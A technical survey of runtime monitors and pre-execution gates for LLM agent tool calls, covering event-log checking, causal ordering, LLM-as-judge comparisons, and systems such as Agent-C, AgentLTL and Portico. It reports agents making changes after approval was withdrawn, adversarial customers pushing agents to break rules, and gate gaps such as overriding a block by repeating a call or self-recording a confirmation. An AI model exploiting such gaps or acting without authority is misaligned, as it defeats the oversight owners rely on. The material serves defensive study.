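gitmoss.fyi lists MarQ as unmaintained, so these results are now mainly evidence about methods. JavaMOP instruments Java programs, so it offers little to a team whose host program is in Python, and a team that does want it would first need to check whether it still receives updates. Work on MonPoly has lasted longer, and *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, reviews more than a decade of it.

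Any of these tools, or the Python program, would be fast enough to check the log of a single agent session. Speed matters when a company checks the sessions of thousands of agents together, or when the log contains system calls. Basin et al. (2014) propose splitting such a log into slices that separate machines can check independently. The release rule allows a split by agent, because no agent's verdict depends on another agent's events, but the exclusive-lock rule needs a split by lock.

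### QEA on the logs of real exams

Kassem, Falcone and Lafourcade's *Monitoring Electronic Exams* applies QEA to logs of real exams that pharmacy students at Université Joseph Fourier in France took on tablets. The exam rules resemble those for agents: only registered candidates may submit answers, candidates must answer the questions in order, and nobody may change an accepted answer. The researchers checked nine such rules on two exams, one with 233 candidates and 40,875 events and the other with 90 candidates and 4,641 events. MarQ took less than 0.8 seconds for each rule on an ordinary PC.

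Four of the nine rules held in both exams. The others failed for different reasons:

- In the first exam, the system accepted two answers from one candidate to the same question. The researchers then weakened the rule to allow a second acceptance of an identical answer, and the log passed. The software had a feature that its specification didn't mention.
- That repeated acceptance also broke a stricter rule, which allowed only one acceptance per question and was there to identify the candidates involved.
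- In the second exam, at least one student could edit an answer after the system had accepted it, and another submitted an answer after time was up.
- In both exams, candidates could move on to a later question before validating the current one.

In the first case, the log alone could not show whether the software or the rule was wrong, so the researchers had to ask the developers. An agent team should expect the same, particularly when it first runs a new rule on old logs.

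The log also limited which rules the researchers could check. The system didn't record when a candidate received a question, so they used the time of the first edit to an answer instead. It recorded nothing about marking, so they couldn't check whether candidates got the right marks. They concluded that universities look for cheating students but not for mistakes or fraud by insiders. A log of tool calls has a similar bias if it records what the agent did but not what the host program did, such as withdrawing a permission.

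MarQ stops when no later event can change the verdict, so it reported only the first candidate who broke a rule. To find the others, Kassem and colleagues added a transition from the failure state to an accepting state, with a condition that could never be true. This made MarQ continue to the end of the log.

The engineers who ran the exam software found QEA easier to understand than the other specification languages the researchers showed them. This finding comes from interviews at one organization, but it is relevant to any team whose engineers have to approve the rules.

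### Missing and repeated events

The monitor's verdict can change if the log is missing even one event. The table shows how this affects the verdict on the release rule in the example log.

| Lost event | Effect |
|---|---|
| open(A, f2) or grant(A, c7) | The monitor misses that leak |
| close(A, f1) or unlock(A, L1) | The monitor reports a leak that didn't happen |
| end(A) | Both leaks become undecided |
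| lock(B, L1) at second 13 | B no longer appears in the result |
| open(A, f1) or lock(A, L1) | None, because A released the resource later |
| A start event, the refused request or use(A, c7) | None |

If the recorder numbers its events, the monitor can at least detect that one is missing and then keep a set of possible states for each binding. Suppose event 6, close(A, f1), is lost. At that point A holds f1, f2 and L1, and the lost event could have released any of them, so each of these bindings could be `held` or `idle`. The later unlock resolves the uncertainty about L1. At end(A), the monitor can report that A certainly leaked c7, because A acquired it after the gap, and may have leaked f1 and f2.

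Only one event is missing, so a human reader can conclude that A didn't close both files and that at least one of them leaked. A monitor that treats each binding separately can't draw this conclusion. Neither the reader nor the monitor can rule out that the missing event opened another file that appears nowhere else in the log.

Another approach is to guess which events are missing from the log. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) does this for business processes using abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. If a log contains close(A, f3) without an earlier open(A, f3), the obvious explanation is that the recorder lost the opening. Such guesses help to repair a log, but they are risky as evidence that an agent obeyed a rule, because a guessed event may be an approval that the agent never obtained.

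Events can also appear twice. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (Hallé, 2017) distinguishes systems that deliver each event at most once, and so may lose some, from systems that deliver each event at least once, and so may repeat some. A repeated `lock` doesn't affect the simple release rule, but a rule that counts re-entrant locks would require a second `unlock`. A repeated `unlock` can hide a leak. If A unlocks L1 and takes it again, and a copy of the first `unlock` then arrives, the monitor wrongly concludes that L1 is free. The monitor should therefore ignore any event whose identifier it has already processed.

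### Late events and logs that disagree

Late events cause little trouble in a finished log, because the program can sort them by timestamp or sequence number before it starts. A monitor that runs alongside the agents cannot do this. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a method for monitoring when messages may arrive late or not at all. For an audit, it is usually simpler to wait until all the recorders have delivered their events.

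Two complete logs may still contradict each other. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2012) addresses both missing entries and contradictions. Suppose the host program recorded that A revoked c7 at second 29, but the credential service has no record of it. The verdict on c7 then depends on which log is right. The verdict that A leaked f2 is the same under both. A program can check the rule against each log, keep the verdicts that agree and mark the rest unresolved.

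No source is best for everything. The credential service determines whether c7 is valid, so the release rule should be checked against its record. The host program has the better record of which agent made the request. If the two records differ on c7, someone should also check whether the credential still works, because an unrevoked credential is a security risk whatever the audit's result.

### A monitor that starts midway

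Sometimes a team adds a rule while agents are already running. If the monitor starts at second 10 of the example log, it detects the leak of c7 but misses the leak of f2, which A opened at second 5. If the rule also forbids releasing a resource without acquiring it, the monitor raises a false alarm when A unlocks L1.

*Retroactive Parametrized Monitoring* (Pedregal, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2023) describes three ways to handle a monitor that starts after the trace has begun. The monitor can act as if the trace began when it started, the rule writer can make the rule account for the unknown earlier events, or the monitor can read those events from a stored log and then continue with live ones. The third gives the right answer as long as the log goes back far enough.

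A monitor that can read past events can also wait to examine a resource until a rule requires it. Their example is the rule that a program may read or write a file only if some program created it earlier. An ordinary monitor has to track every file from its creation. Theirs does nothing until a program reads or writes a file, and then searches the log for that file's creation. For the release rule, a monitor could wait even longer, doing nothing until end(A) and then fetching A's acquisitions and releases from the log. But it couldn't report what A holds during the session.

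Pedregal and colleagues tested the idea on records from a university network, looking for attacks that flood one address with traffic. Each batch contained roughly 360,000 to 420,000 records. The method that looked back took 9 to 18 percent longer than the ordinary method of following every address from the start. However, its memory use stayed almost constant until it detected an attack, while the ordinary method's memory use grew steadily.

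Another version took 2 to 16 seconds instead of 16 to 21 minutes. It first read a summary of the whole batch and checked individual records only if the summary suggested an attack. This works only if every violation shows up in the summary. For the release rule, the number of acquisitions minus the number of releases would be a poor summary, because an extra close of one file can hide the leak of another. The set of resources that the agent acquired but never released would catch such a leak, but it would miss a file that the agent closed, reopened and left open. A reliable summary for this rule therefore takes about as much work as the full check.

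### Agents without a common order

A log from several machines may put events in an order that none of the agents observed. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. One agent tests a patch, and another, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the committer receives this result. A later test fails, but the committer merges the patch before the message about the failure arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so the committer seems to have ignored a failure it could not have known about.

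Bollig therefore uses causal order. One event comes before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Two events with no chain between them are unordered. Agents can track this order with vector clocks. Each agent counts its own events and stores the highest count it knows of for every other agent. It attaches these counts to each message it sends. The receiver keeps the higher of the two counts for each agent, then adds one to its own count for the receipt.

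Suppose A, B and the lock service for L1 run on three machines with unreliable clocks. The table gives the vector clock after each event, starting with A's unlock.

| Event | A | Lock service | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends its unlock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The service receives the unlock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B sends its lock request | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The service receives the request | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The service sends B the lock | 1 | 3 | 1 |
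| B receives the lock | 1 | 3 | 2 |

When B receives the lock, its vector clock has a 1 for A, so A's unlock came first whatever the timestamps are. The clocks don't order A's unlock and B's request, because neither event's clock includes the other event. The method requires the lock service to take part, and an outside provider probably won't. In that case, the checker has to use the sequence numbers in the service's replies to determine who held the lock when.

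Bollig's Causal Past Logic builds on this order. It has the "since" operator S and an operator @, which moves to the latest event of another agent that the current agent could know about. Part of the merge rule reads:

```
@TestRunner( (status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed )
```

As of the test runner's latest known event, the tests must have passed, with no failure or new round of testing since. The rule also requires the result to belong to the patch that the committer wants to merge. The committer in the example satisfies the rule because news of the failure had not reached it.

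To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps the last known truth value of every part of the formula for every other agent, and sends these values with its messages. Bollig proved that the result always agrees with the definition of the logic, and checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean. With four agents and the full merge rule, the monitor took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a test with 32 agents, it added 17 kilobytes to each message.

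The monitor runs during the workflow, but recording the vector clock with each event would let an auditor reconstruct afterward what information could have reached each agent. The auditor should use causal order to decide whether the committer broke a rule, because that depends on the information the committer had when it acted. An auditor checking whether a faulty patch got into the product should also count a failed test whose result reached the committer too late.

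### Asking a language model to read the log

A team could give a language model the log and a rule in plain English and ask whether the agent broke the rule, instead of writing the rule in a formal language. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this approach with a formal monitor. In the paper's method, a language model only labels each step with the facts true at that step, such as "the agent delivered package 1". A program then applies an LTL formula to the labels using progression, which rewrites the formula after every event.

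Alamdari and colleagues had language-model agents deliver packages, cook a meal in a text game and carry out a simple science experiment, each under rules about the order of actions. To check the logs, they had some models judge them directly, with or without examples of obeying and breaking each rule, while others only supplied labels for the formal monitor. They scored each method on how many violations it found and how many of its reports were correct.

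The formal monitor did best in all three settings. Even with a small model as labeller, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so they had trouble with the order of events.

The comparison slightly favours the formal monitor, because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. A judge whose interpretation of an English rule differed from the formula would lose points. The examples given to some judges should have reduced this problem, and the researchers found that more precise wording did not reliably improve accuracy.

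A further experiment avoided the problem by using artificial logs and simple questions, such as whether event A happened and event B followed later. Smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated the two events, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The largest models answered this question well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps. But when the rule had many branches, their accuracy also fell as the gap, the number of rules or the number of facts per step increased.

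The models in these experiments included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and none could use tools. Newer models may well do better. A current model with access to Python could write and run a checker like the twelve-line program above. This would be better than having the model read each log, because engineers can review and test the program once and then apply it to every session.

A formal monitor has another advantage for release rules, because the recorder already supplies events such as acquire(A, f2) in structured form and no language model has to label them. A wrong label affects the monitor in the same way as a lost or invented event. Labeling was the weak point in the package task, where every model was right only 77 to 79 percent of the time, compared with at least 98 percent in the science task.

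These experiments used LTL formulas about fixed objects, so they don't test how well QEA, with its variables for agents and resources, works on agent logs. They suggest how to divide the work when a rule depends on the meaning of a text, as in "the agent must explain the fee before it charges the customer". A language model can check whether a message explains the fee and record the answer as an event. The monitor can then check whether that event came before the charge.

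## Permission rules and blocking calls before they run

A gate can apply the rule that an agent must explain a fee before it charges the customer. When the model proposes the charge, the trace either contains the explanation or doesn't, and no later event can change that. Every permission rule works this way, because it depends only on the events so far and the proposed call. For each proposal, the gate does the following:

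1. It extends the trace with the proposed call, as if the call had run.
2. It checks whether the longer trace is a bad prefix, meaning one that no continuation can repair.
3. If so, it refuses the call. Otherwise the tool runs.
4. The recorder writes down what actually happened, and the gate updates its state from that record.

Step 4 has to use the outcome of the call rather than the proposal. In the example log, B asked for L1 at second 9 and the lock service refused. A gate that counted the proposal as an acquisition would then let B unlock a lock that A held.

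### Three rules on the example log

Permission rules are easiest to write with operators that refer to past events. Besides S ("since"), introduced earlier, two more are useful here. O p ("once") means that p is true at this event or was true at an earlier one, and Y p ("yesterday") means that p was true at the previous event.

```
authenticate before access:
  G ∀a ∀c ( access(a, c) → O identify(a, c) )

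use a credential only between grant and revocation:
  G ∀a ∀k ( use(a, k) → ( ¬(revoke(a, k) ∨ end(a)) S grant(a, k) ) )

only the holder releases a lock:
  G ∀a ∀r ( release(a, r) → Y( ¬release(a, r) S acquire(a, r) ) )
```

In the first rule, c is a customer, so identifying one customer doesn't allow access to another's records. The second rule treats the end of a session like a revocation. The third needs Y because otherwise ¬release(a, r) would be evaluated at the release itself, where it is false, and the rule would forbid every release.

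The table applies the last two rules to the example log. The proposals at seconds 12 and 22 are in the log, and the other two are invented.

| Proposal | Relevant past | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| unlock(B, L1) at second 10 | A holds L1 | refuse |
| unlock(A, L1) at second 12 | A took L1 at second 3 | allow |
| use(A, c7) at second 22 | A received c7 at second 20 | allow |
| use(A, c7) at second 31 | A's session ended at second 30 | refuse |

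The last refusal applies only to calls that pass through the gate. Nobody revoked c7, so any other program with a copy can still use it.

Enforcing the third rule with the earlier exclusive-lock automaton requires adding two error transitions for releases: one from `held` to `error` when x ≠ h, and one from `free` to `error` for any agent.

### When permission changes after the check

Time passes between the gate's decision and the tool's effect. If A and B both propose to lock L1 while it is free, the gate may allow both before either outcome arrives, and then only the lock service prevents a conflict. A person may also withdraw an approval after the gate has allowed a call but before the call takes effect.

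*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests whether agents notice when approval is withdrawn during a task. In each of 18 tasks, an agent read data, prepared a change and wrote it to a local service. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions held, and in some runs the owner altered these partway through. A GPT model with no gate made the change without authority in 25 of 36 such runs. When it had a tool for looking up the current status, it used the tool after the alteration in 34 of 36 runs, and the number of unauthorized changes fell to two.

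A status tool therefore helped a lot, but it still relied on the model to call it. In the study's protected version, the program rechecks the authority under a lock when it writes, so the check doesn't depend on the model. A host program that handles one call at a time gets much of the same protection for events it controls. If someone else can withdraw an approval or credential, the final check should happen as close to the effect as possible.

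### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for writing gates. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. Their example concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent makes a transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses and asks the user to confirm.

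A trigger can be an action that is about to run, a change in the environment, the end of the task, or an event specific to one field, such as a car detecting a red light. The four responses are `user_inspection`, which asks the user; `llm_self_examine`, which has a language model reconsider the step; `invoke_action`, which runs an action chosen in advance; and `stop`, which halts the agent. `llm_self_examine` is the weakest, because the outcome again depends on a model's judgement.

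The language has no operator for "earlier". A condition is a list of yes-or-no functions, each possibly negated, written in ordinary code. To require authentication before access, a team would need a function such as `customer_identified` that searches the history. The rule stays short, but a reviewer who reads only the rule can't tell whether the function checks the order of events correctly. One remedy is to have a monitor like the one described above track the history, so that the function only reads the monitor's current state.

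The trigger at the end of the task, `agent_finish`, is useful for release rules. With a function and an action of its own, a team could write:

```
rule @close_files
trigger agent_finish
check holds_open_file
enforce invoke_action(close_open_files)
end
```

This rule closes the files instead of reporting the leak. It works only if the task ends normally, so a crash would still leave resources unreleased.

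Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions in ten categories of household-robot tasks, with delays measured in milliseconds. These results are good evidence that a gate can intercept calls with little delay. Because the tests mostly concerned dangerous individual actions, such as running harmful code or causing a fire, they are weak evidence about rules on the order of calls.

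### Predicates for order

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, has a rule language with built-in support for the order of tool calls. The table gives the language's four main predicates, where P and Q are tools and φ, φ1 and φ2 are conditions.

| Predicate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | ∀t: P at t → φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | ∃t: P at t ∧ φ |
| Before(P, φ1, Q, φ2) | ∀t: (P at t ∧ φ1) → ∃u < t: Q at u ∧ φ2 |
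| After(P, φ1, Q, φ2) | ∀t: (P at t ∧ φ1) → ∃u > t: Q at u ∧ φ2 |

A fifth predicate, Seq, requires a call to P and a later call to Q. Rules can combine all five with "and", "or" and "not".

Conditions in a Before rule may refer to the output of an earlier call and may query the tools' current data through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. The authentication rule for a shop's customer-service agent does both. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer's identity, and the order must exist and belong to that customer.

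The last condition matters because a customer can identify herself correctly and still request something she isn't allowed to access. In one test, a customer did this by asking to return a laptop from somebody else's order. An agent guarded by AgentSpec rules tried to fetch the order's details. Agent-C blocked the same call because the customer didn't match the order's owner. The functions in AgentSpec rules can run any code, so they could have made the same comparison. The failure may be due more to how the researchers wrote the rules than to the language.

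Each of these predicates compares at most two calls, which isn't enough for the credential rule if an agent can receive the same credential twice. Consider these two traces:

```
grant, use, revoke, grant, use, revoke
grant, use, revoke, use, grant, use, revoke
```

In the first trace, the agent always receives a new grant after a revocation before using the credential again. In the second, it uses the credential after a revocation without a new grant. Any combination of the five predicates that refers only to these calls gives both traces the same verdict, because for every pair of call types, the traces match on whether each call of one type has a call of the other before it or after it. Giving every grant a new number solves this. An author can then require an earlier grant with the same number and use a negated Seq to forbid a revocation followed by a use. Alternatively, a state check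 can query the credential service to see whether c7 is still valid, which also covers revocations by people.

### How Agent-C decides about a call

Agent-C turns each decision into a question for Z3, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Such programs are known as SMT solvers. The steps are:

1. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and writes the result as a formula that fixes the event at each position.
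2. It joins this formula to the formulas for all the rules, and to a requirement that the session end at some point and stay ended.
3. Z3 looks for a continuation that makes the whole formula true.
4. If Z3 finds one, the tool runs. If there is none, Agent-C refuses the call.

According to the published algorithm, Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 returns a positive result, so it also refuses a call if Z3 returns no result within its two-minute limit.

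Kamath and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which every possible continuation would have to obey the rules. They rejected it because an agent could nearly always break a rule later, so the gate would refuse almost everything.

When Agent-C refuses a call, the model gets another chance. With an open model, whose word probabilities the program can read, Agent-C deletes the refused call back to the tool's name and generates a new one, with a penalty on repeating the violation. With a commercial model, it has to send the whole prompt again. If no acceptable call appears within a set number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's next prompt. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a sampling temperature of zero, where resending the same prompt will usually produce the same call, so most of that model's corrections probably come after the error message.

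Deleting part of a call wastes less output than starting again. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the program discarded about 18 output tokens per model call with deletion and 257 with a repeated prompt. Task success was 42.1 percent with deletion and 36.5 percent without it. Neither method let a forbidden call through.

The checks take time. Across the retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 seconds with no gate.

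### Results on retail and airline tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They ran 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each. The table gives percentages for the two commercial models, first without a gate and then with one.

| Model and tasks | Sessions that obeyed the rules | Sessions that obeyed the rules and completed the task |
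|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 |

According to the paper's summary, conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. These averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule, and those tasks sharply lower Claude's average. Without a gate, Claude obeyed the rules in only 23.5 percent of the adversarial retail sessions. The summary's task success figures, 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, don't follow from the results by domain, so the table is more reliable.

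Task success rose in all four rows, but the measure favours a gate because a session counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and obeys the rules. A session without a gate counts as a failure if the agent finished a return correctly but looked up the order too early. Some of the improvement may therefore come from sessions that already ended well for the customer. The results do show that, for these two models, blocking didn't prevent more successes than it added.

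Blocking did not always give the highest success rate. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent succeeded 38.7 percent of the time with AgentSpec rules and 35.8 percent with Agent-C, although it obeyed the rules in only 79.3 percent of the AgentSpec sessions.

### What 100 percent means

The conformance score measures whether the final trace obeys the specified rules, and the gate refuses every call that would make obeying them impossible. If the score and the gate use the same formal rules, a correct program must score 100 percent, whatever model it controls. The result still tests the software, because a faulty gate or an unrecorded call could have lowered the score, but it doesn't show that the rules match the shop's policy.

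For one published rule, the written policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version tests the gift card condition only by checking whether the payment method's name contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks this, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as conforming.

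A rule can also depend on evidence that the model creates. Some changes to an order need the customer's confirmation, so the researchers gave the agent a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records a confirmation in the trace. The model decides when to call the tool, so it could satisfy the rule without asking the customer, and the session could still score 100 percent. A better design has the host program record the confirmation when the customer clicks a button or types an answer.

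The harm score on the adversarial tasks is more independent evidence, because the researchers listed by hand the calls that would cause the damage in each task. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the damage in 29.4 percent of adversarial retail sessions and 11.8 percent of airline ones, and GPT-5 in 3.9 and 2.0 percent. With Agent-C, neither model caused it in any session. Each domain had only 17 adversarial tasks. Both models date from 2025, so the rates without a gate may differ for current models.

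### A release that is still due

Agent-C can state the release rule with After, but its gate enforces that rule much less strongly than a permission rule. As long as A can still close f2, some continuation satisfies the rule, so Z3 never rejects a call because of it.

The test runs only at the end of the session. If f2 is still open, the session gets an error status and the published algorithm discards the model's final text. The model gets another attempt after a refused tool call but not after this failure, even though it might well close f2 if the next prompt reminded it to. A team that uses After rules should add such a reminder.

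The formal guarantee has the same gap. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session ending with the normal marker obeys the rules, but their theorem does not cover sessions that end with the error marker. Their example policies use Before, so the test results provide little evidence of how often agents would fail to release a resource.

Checking all rules together does help with release in one way. It detects conflicting rules, as the combined monitor does for withdrawn permissions, so a gate can stop an agent from acquiring a resource that the rules forbid it to release. If one rule requires A to close every file it opens and another forbids A ever to close f2, Z3 rejects open(A, f2). This works only for conflicts written in the rules. If closing f2 needs a manager's approval, the solver treats approval as possible and doesn't reject open(A, f2).

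### Blocking with a warning

The gate in *AgentLTL* also extends the trace with the proposed call, but it sorts the rules in advance so that during the run it checks only those with bad prefixes. It checks the others, such as "the agent eventually closes the file", when the session ends. The gate can check a rule with a limit, such as "within five steps", during the run, but blocking alone can't make the agent take the missing step.

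The same predicate name can mean different things in these languages, so anyone moving rules between them should check the definitions. In Agent-C, Before takes the later call as its first argument, and a session that never makes that call satisfies the rule. In AgentLTL, Before(identify, access) takes the earlier call first, compares only the first occurrence of each call, and is false if either is missing. An agent that identified a customer but never needed to access an order would therefore fail the rule. One identification would also satisfy the rule for every later customer, unless the rule also compared the calls' arguments.

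*AgentLTL* compares three ways of running the same rules. In the baseline, the agent runs freely and the program scores the trace afterward. With block-and-warn, the gate stops a forbidden call and returns the reason, but if the model immediately repeats the identical call, the gate treats this as a deliberate decision and lets it run. With soft-block, the gate keeps blocking the call even if the model repeats it, and ends the session after three violations of the same rule.

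Seven models each did 360 runs in each setting. The tools performed simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so the tasks tested whether a model could follow a procedure with loops and branches. The score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied, so 0.9 doesn't mean 90 percent of runs were free of violations.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
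| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the score for five models and lowered it for two, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B. These two had the highest baseline scores, so they had the least room to improve. The paper offers no firm explanation for the losses. On average, the share of correct answers rose by about two percentage points.

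Soft-block produced the lowest score for three models, although the paper's text says four. When a session ends early, the agent never makes the remaining required calls, and each missing call counts as a violation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.867 with warnings and 0.530 with forced endings, which suggests that it could correct many of its mistakes when given another attempt. A warning that allows another attempt is therefore a sensible default for mistakes that do no damage. The exception for repeated calls isn't suitable for a rule that protects other people's data, because the model can override the gate by repeating the call.

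These were artificial tasks in which an abandoned run harmed nobody. *AgentLTL* warns that stopping a real workflow can itself cause harm, for example by leaving a multi-step transaction half finished. In the example log, if a gate had ended A's session at second 6, A would have been holding f1, f2 and L1, and B would have been waiting for a lock that A could no longer release. Before a gate ends a session, the host program needs a way to release what the agent holds, undo the unfinished work or hand it to a person.

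### Permission as something to give back

A grant of permission is itself a resource that an agent acquires, uses for a while, and should lose when the reason for it has passed. In the example log, A received c7 at second 20 and used it at second 22, but could have kept using it until second 30. A permission rule that only requires an earlier grant would have allowed the continued use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, gives this problem its name and describes a gate, Portico, that takes permissions back. His main example is a coding task. An agent has to pass a new timeout setting from one file, `api.py`, to another, `serialization.py`. A written contract for the task lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each later permission. The task runs like this:

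1. The agent starts with access to `api.py`, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It asks to read some packaging notes. The contract never allows this, so Portico refuses.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`. The contract allows this, and Portico issues a handle, which is a reference valid only for this task, this file and this grant.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
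5. The tests pass. Portico withdraws the handle before it considers the agent's next call.
6. If the agent tries the old handle again, Portico refuses the call before it has any effect.

Portico withdraws the permission in response to events the model can't fake, such as the result of tests the gate launched or a decision by an authenticated user, so the agent doesn't have to return it. The permission stays in place if the model only writes that it has finished the subtask. To get the permission back after it is withdrawn, the agent needs a new grant based on a new trusted event.

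The main experiment compared Portico with an otherwise identical gate that never withdrew a handle. Both issued the same permissions at the same moments, and the agent completed its task in all ten runs with each. When the agent later tried to read the file again, Portico refused in every run, while the other gate always allowed it. In six further cases, the later action was a write to a file, a change to a code repository's data or a connection to a network. Portico blocked all six, and the other gate allowed them.

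These results are close to what the two designs guarantee, because a handle that nobody withdraws will keep working. They confirm that Portico enforces its rules, but they don't show that agents often misuse old permissions, and Santos-Grueiro says the tests don't estimate how often attacks would succeed. In another part of the study, the main comparisons, the scoring has the same limit as Agent-C's because the same contract defined both what Portico should block and what counted as a violation. The six further cases avoid this because they used a separate scoring file that the gate never read.

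Portico also hides expired handles from the list of options the model receives, but it isn't clear that this adds much to the protection provided by the check at the moment of the call. A gate that used the same checks but showed every option also blocked all six late actions. It refused more forbidden proposals than Portico in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

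Withdrawing permissions can keep agents from finishing tasks. On a set of coding tasks that needed access beyond the starting files, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. With only the starting permissions and no way to request more, they completed 21 percent. In a supplementary test on real code repositories, they completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when the gate never withdrew a permission. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new grant.

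For most teams, this overhead seems worthwhile for permissions that can do lasting damage, such as writing to a production database or using a payment credential. It is harder to justify for reading ordinary source files. Choosing the event that ends a permission needs the most care, because the agent may still need a file after the tests pass.

The guarantee also depends on every call going through the gate. If several calls can run at once, the gate must also recheck a handle immediately before the call takes effect. For c7, the host program should keep the real token and give the model only a handle. Withdrawing the handle then stops the agent from using the token, even if the handle remains in the conversation. The host program should still revoke c7 at the service that issued it, since a copy of the token may exist elsewhere.

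## Making sure resources are released

A gate can withdraw the handle to c7 without the agent's help, but it can't close a file by refusing calls. In the example log, A leaked f2 and c7 without proposing any forbidden calls. To make sure resources are released, the host program can keep the session open, remind the agent, make the releasing call itself, or accept only resources that expire on their own.

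### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program that is about to break one. Such a monitor has to evaluate each run separately, using only the events so far. If those events break the rule, the monitor can't wait for later events to repair the violation, because the program might stop before they happen. It must also reject every bad run after a finite number of events. Only safety properties meet these conditions. Permission rules are usually safety properties, and Basin (2012) gives access control based on past events as an example.

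The release rule is a liveness property, so a monitor of this type can't enforce it. To rule out every violation, the monitor would have to stop A before A's first `open`, because the run might end right after that call with the file still open.

Forbidding the session to end until an opened resource is closed turns the rule into a safety property, G(open → (¬end W close)). This still doesn't guarantee that the resource is released. A gate can enforce the new rule by refusing `end` when the model returns its final answer, but it can't prevent a power failure. If the gate stops A halfway through the session, the trace may contain no `end` and so satisfy the formula even though f2 is still open.

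Monitors can enforce more rules if they can change the sequence of actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can suppress an action that a program attempts or insert one that it didn't attempt. An edit automaton has to be sound, so the resulting trace must always obey the rule. It also has to be transparent, so if a run already obeyed the rule, the automaton must leave it unchanged or replace it with an equivalent one.

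Their main technique is a monitor that holds back the program's actions but lets the program continue as if they had happened. Once the whole sequence obeys the rule, the monitor carries out the actions it held back. Database transactions work in a similar way.

One of their examples is almost exactly the release rule: whenever a program opens a resource, it must eventually close it. With a single resource, the monitor can hold back each `open` until the matching `close` arrives. With two resources, a program that never stops can defeat this method:

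```
open 1, open 2, close 1, open 1, close 2, open 2, close 1, open 1, ...
```

Every `open` has a later `close`, so the run satisfies the rule. But after the first event, at least one resource is always open, so the monitor can never carry out the actions it held back and would block a correct program forever. Ligatti and colleagues therefore conclude that edit automata can enforce the rule only for a single resource.

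The problem disappears if every run ends, because edit automata can then enforce any rule that a program can check on a finite trace, as long as the empty trace obeys it. Agent sessions normally end, so in theory edit automata can enforce the release rule for any number of resources.

In practice, an agent couldn't do its work if the monitor delayed its actions. In the example log, A always holds something from second 2 until the end of its session, so the monitor would hold back all of A's calls from then on and never carry them out. A would leak nothing because it would never have opened anything, but the model needs the contents of f1 before it can choose its next call. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same limit for email, since a monitor can't pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply.

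Falcone and colleagues also build monitors that delay events, with an operation for each of the four verdicts. The monitor stores new events while the rule is currently violated and passes them on when the rule is currently satisfied. It halts the program at a permanent violation and turns off once the rule is permanently satisfied. A release rule is currently violated whenever a file is in use, so this monitor would also delay the agent's work.

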